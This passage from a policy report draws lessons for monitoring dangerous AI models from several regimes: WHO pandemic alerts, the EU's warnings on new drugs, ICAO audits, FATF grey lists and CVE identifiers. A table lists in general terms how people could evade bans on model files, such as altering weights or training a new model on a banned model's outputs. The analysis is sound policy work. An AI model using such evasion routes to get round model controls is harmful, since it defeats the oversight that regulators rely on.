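The search of public sources worked well. Wuhan's health authority sent urgent notices to the city's hospitals on 30 December, and a Chinese news site reported one of them the next morning. The WHO learned of the outbreak from an alert based on that report, from Taiwanese officials who had seen the news, and from its China office, which had read a public bulletin.

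The formal procedure was much slower. The panel blamed the regulations' confidentiality and verification requirements. It concluded that the outbreak probably met the conditions for an emergency by 22 January. It also thought the WHO could have told countries to assume that the disease was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise.

However, an earlier declaration might have changed little. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* reports that after the eight days lost in January, many governments did very little for a month. The panel called February 2020 a "lost month", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. The panel acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight, but its chronology shows that most of the delay came after the alarm.

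Members amended the regulations in 2024, and the amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a higher alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely and overwhelming health systems, or is at high risk of doing so. They also require each country to name an authority that coordinates its response. A new committee helps countries apply the rules but cannot punish anyone. Members rejected a proposal for a lower-level "early action alert", which would have been more useful than the higher alarm in early January 2020. Eleven countries, including the United States, initially rejected the amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve the changes first.

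An AI monitor could set several alert levels and agree in advance on the response to each, such as pausing downloads at the lowest. Stein and colleagues cite similar evidence from hospitals, where incident reporting works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action. The panel's precautionary rule also supports not counting an open-weight model's safeguards as protection until outsiders have attacked them.

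### New drugs and their chemical variants

The EU's Early Warning System for new psychoactive substances began in 1997. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) runs it with national authorities and the police agency Europol. In 2025 countries reported 50 substances for the first time, and the total under observation reached 1,050, according to EUDA (2026). More than 100 of them are synthetic opioids, some so strong that one gram contains several thousand lethal doses, as Euronews (2026) reports.

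#### From a seizure to a ban

A case usually starts when customs officers or police seize an unfamiliar powder. A forensic laboratory measures the masses of the powder's molecules and their fragments and compares the pattern with a library of known drugs. If nothing matches, chemists use further tests to work out the structure. The national authority sends the structure, the measurements and the details of the seizure to the EUDA. The EUDA checks that the substance is new and notifies the other countries, whose laboratories can then recognise it.

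Most substances stay under observation. If one appears to threaten health across the EU, a timetable applies.

1. The EUDA asks countries for information and has five weeks to write a first report.
2. The European Commission has two weeks to decide whether to request a full risk assessment.
3. A scientific committee assesses the evidence, and the EUDA delivers its report within six weeks.
4. The Commission can then add the substance to the EU's legal definition of a drug, and member states have up to six months to apply the ban.

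The whole process takes at least nine months if everyone uses all the time allowed, plus however long the Commission needs to draft the measure. National governments can ban the substance sooner. About 13 other new substances will have appeared by the end of the third step.

The EUDA has therefore added faster ways to warn people. According to the agency, in 2025 it launched a European Drug Alert System for serious risks and a separate system for assessing threats, which produced a pilot study of strong opioids in the Baltic region. Warnings can reach hospitals and drug users without a change in the law.

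#### Bans on whole families

Drug makers learned to get around bans by changing a few atoms in a drug's molecule. In April 2010, Britain tried to prevent this by banning the stimulant mephedrone together with most of its chemical relatives. Sellers switched to naphyrone, a related stimulant whose structure lay just outside the ban's definition, and Britain had to ban that too in July.

China had controlled about 25 fentanyl-type opioids one at a time before it banned the whole class in May 2019. New fentanyl variants became much rarer in Europe, but nitazenes, a class of opioids with a different structure, replaced them. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. Class bans made evasion harder, because chemists had to find a new class instead of a new variant, but did not end it.

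In 2016 Britain went further and banned the supply of almost anything psychoactive, with exceptions such as alcohol, coffee and medicines. A government review two years later found that high-street shops had largely stopped selling these drugs. Some of the trade had moved to street dealers, and use continued among homeless people.

These three kinds of law have close equivalents for a banned AI model.

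| What the law covers | Equivalent for AI models | How people could evade it | Whom it could affect unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each named substance | Files with listed fingerprints | Change any weight | Hardly anyone |
| A chemical family | Every derivative of the banned model | Use another base model, or train a new one on the banned model's answers | Makers of harmless derivatives |
| Any substance with a given effect | Every model above a danger threshold | Publish faster than authorities can test | Makers of useful models that also have a dangerous ability |

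A list of fingerprints would be nearly useless by itself, because altering a model can take a few minutes, while making a new drug takes a chemist, equipment and raw materials. Alibaba's Qwen family gains more derivatives in a day than Europe gains new drugs in a year. A ban on every derivative would cover nearly all altered copies without further tests, if the monitor could prove which model they came from.

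A rule covering every derivative of a banned model would also restrict many harmless models. Chemists have a similar complaint about laws that control whole families of drugs, which can require a licence for research on a substance that nobody abuses. The rule could therefore allow exemptions. A derivative of a banned model would stay off the hubs until its maker, or an approved laboratory, showed that the dangerous ability had been permanently removed. Experiments with altered models have found that this is very hard to show, so exemptions would probably be rare for large derivatives and easier to get for small ones that use only part of the parent model.

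The EU's exchange of laboratory data would be easier to adopt. An institute that identified a dangerous derivative would send the others the model's fingerprint, the name of its likely parent and a short set of prompts that reveal the dangerous ability. The other institutes could then recognise the model, and close copies of it, without repeating the full evaluation.

### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets safety standards for flying, has audited its member states since 1999. Its auditors assess governments rather than airlines. They ask hundreds of questions about a government's laws and how it trains inspectors, licenses pilots, approves aircraft and investigates accidents. The score is the percentage of questions with a satisfactory answer. Trager and colleagues borrowed from ICAO for their proposal to certify countries' AI regulation.

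ICAO auditors raise a "significant safety concern" if they find that a government has created an immediate danger by letting an airline or airport operate without meeting minimum standards. The government gets a short time to correct the problem before ICAO tells other states. If the problem persists, ICAO publishes it. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but each country can decide which foreign airlines may land.

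In Thailand, the pressure seems to have worked. ICAO audited the country in January 2015 and found that its aviation authority had not properly checked the airlines it licensed. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights that spring, before ICAO published its concern in June. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017. The flight restrictions probably influenced Thailand more than the published concern did, but without the audit, other governments would have had less reason to impose them.

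Audit scores are weaker evidence of how a regulator will behave under pressure. The United States scored well above the world average, yet its aviation regulator had let Boeing handle much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response similarly found that countries' preparedness scores did not predict how well they coped with COVID-19. The United States had ranked first on one of the indexes.

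Poor countries have few inspectors and little money to hire more. An audit can identify what they lack without providing the means to fix it. Stein and colleagues cite research in which accident monitoring and investigation sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Applying the same rule to every state may therefore mainly penalise those with the fewest resources.

The part of ICAO's method most useful for AI is its audit of regulators. A government that promised to test models would have to show that it had qualified testers, legal powers and a procedure for acting on bad results. To avoid the mistake made with the 737 MAX, auditors would also repeat a few of the government's tests, particularly those it had left to developers. As in aviation, the government would have a set period to correct a failure before the auditors published it.

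### The financial watchdog's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them, most through regional bodies that work with it. Experts from other countries check whether each jurisdiction's laws meet the recommendations and, separately, whether the laws work in practice, for example whether prosecutors bring cases and courts confiscate criminal money.

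A country with poor results usually has a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF can put it on its "grey list" and agree an action plan with its government. Reviewers visit before the country comes off the list. The FATF also keeps a "black list" of countries whose failures are so serious that it asks other countries to take special measures against them. By 2025 these were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

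#### Whether listing changes conduct

Banks treat customers from a grey-listed country as riskier and require more checks, which makes trade and borrowing slower and more expensive. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that foreign capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of national income after a country was grey-listed. The true figure could be smaller, because the effect of listing is hard to separate from the effect of the problems that led to it.

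Governments respond to being listed. Pakistan, on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, completed the 34 steps in its two action plans before the FATF removed it. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing into line with the standards faster than other countries did. There is much less clear evidence that the lists reduce money laundering, which is harder to observe than a change in the law.

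One experiment suggests that firms' conduct can fall far short of the law. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies for clients, posing as consultants who wanted to hide their identity. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for the identification that international standards require. Firms in well-known tax havens followed these standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

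#### Who gets listed

The FATF's first list of uncooperative jurisdictions, published in 2000, named 15, none of them FATF members. The FATF has since put some of its members on the grey list, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. But it did not list the United States after reviewers gave it the lowest rating in 2016 for the transparency of company ownership. This may have followed the rules, since a country can do badly on one recommendation without qualifying for the list, but it looked unfair to the small states the FATF had listed.

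Listing can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Some banks find it cheaper to drop customers in a listed country than to check them, which can cut off charities and migrants who send money home. The FATF changed its criteria in October 2024 to concentrate on its own members, on rich countries and on countries with large financial sectors. It also gave the poorest countries two years to improve before a possible listing.

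A list of countries that fail to act on dangerous models would need similar protections from the start. The list would probably affect China and the United States least, as would the trade limits that Trager and colleagues propose. Governments would soon stop taking it seriously if the monitor listed only small states while larger ones hosted most of the dangerous files.

The FATF gives each listed government an action plan with a clear way off the list, and its reviewers measure what happens in practice. Both are worth copying. For AI models, reviewers could, for example, add a special entry with a harmless model's fingerprint to the list of banned files, upload that model, and see how long a hub takes to remove it. They would need the hub operator's advance consent to occasional tests.

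### A shared list of software flaws

When researchers found a serious flaw in the widely used program Log4j in 2021, security teams around the world called it CVE-2021-44228. The label came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which has given publicly known software flaws unique identifiers since 1999. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the programme, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it.

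No treaty requires anyone to use the identifiers. More than 400 organisations in dozens of countries can assign them, including software companies, security firms and national cybersecurity centres. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the product's manufacturer. If the manufacturer belongs to the programme, it reserves an identifier and later publishes a record with a short description, the affected versions and at least one public reference. If it doesn't, the researcher can ask another participant or MITRE for an identifier.

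The programme published about 40,000 records in 2024, far more than one office could have researched alone. People use the numbers because they are free and useful. A hospital, for example, can search its software for a number without guessing whether two differently worded warnings concern the same flaw.

A separate US database, run by NIST, adds severity ratings and other details that the identifiers lack. In February 2024 its staff fell behind, and thousands of flaws soon had an identifier but no official analysis. The programme had been able to grow because hundreds of organisations assigned identifiers, but most of the analysis still depended on one office.

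Letting manufacturers number flaws in their own products also creates a conflict of interest, since a company may prefer not to acknowledge a flaw. Researchers can appeal to a higher level of the programme if a manufacturer refuses to number a flaw, and a record can be marked as disputed.

#### The funding scare of 2025

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that government funding for the CVE programme would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, after alarm across the security industry, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension used an option in a $57.8 million contract that ran only until 16 March 2026. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that CISA did not answer questions about what would happen after that.

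The scare prompted people to look for alternatives. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* describes a new non-profit CVE Foundation that aims to give the programme lasting support and international governance. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database of flaws in May 2025, though EU law had already required it to create one. Having several databases protects against the failure of any one, but they would bring back the original problem if they gave the same flaw different names.

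The programme kept its funding past the next deadline. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and the money appears to have moved to a protected part of CISA's budget, according to unnamed sources in CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Published minutes found by CSO show that the programme's board was told in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". A sudden stop is now less likely, but a single government still pays for a service used worldwide, and a future administration could reverse the decision.

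Identifiers would be one of the cheapest parts of an AI monitoring system to create. Hubs, developers and testing institutes could each issue numbers for models under common rules, without any government having to sign an agreement first. Each number would point to the monitor's record of a model, so if two laboratories published different scores, readers could check whether both had tested the same files. Developers could number their own models but should have no say over whether threat reports appear under those numbers.

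To avoid a similar funding scare, several governments could each commit money to the register for five years, with none paying more than perhaps a quarter of the cost. If one withdrew, the others would have time to replace its share. The rules could also let anyone keep a complete copy of the public records, so that if the organisation running the register closed, another could continue with the same numbers.
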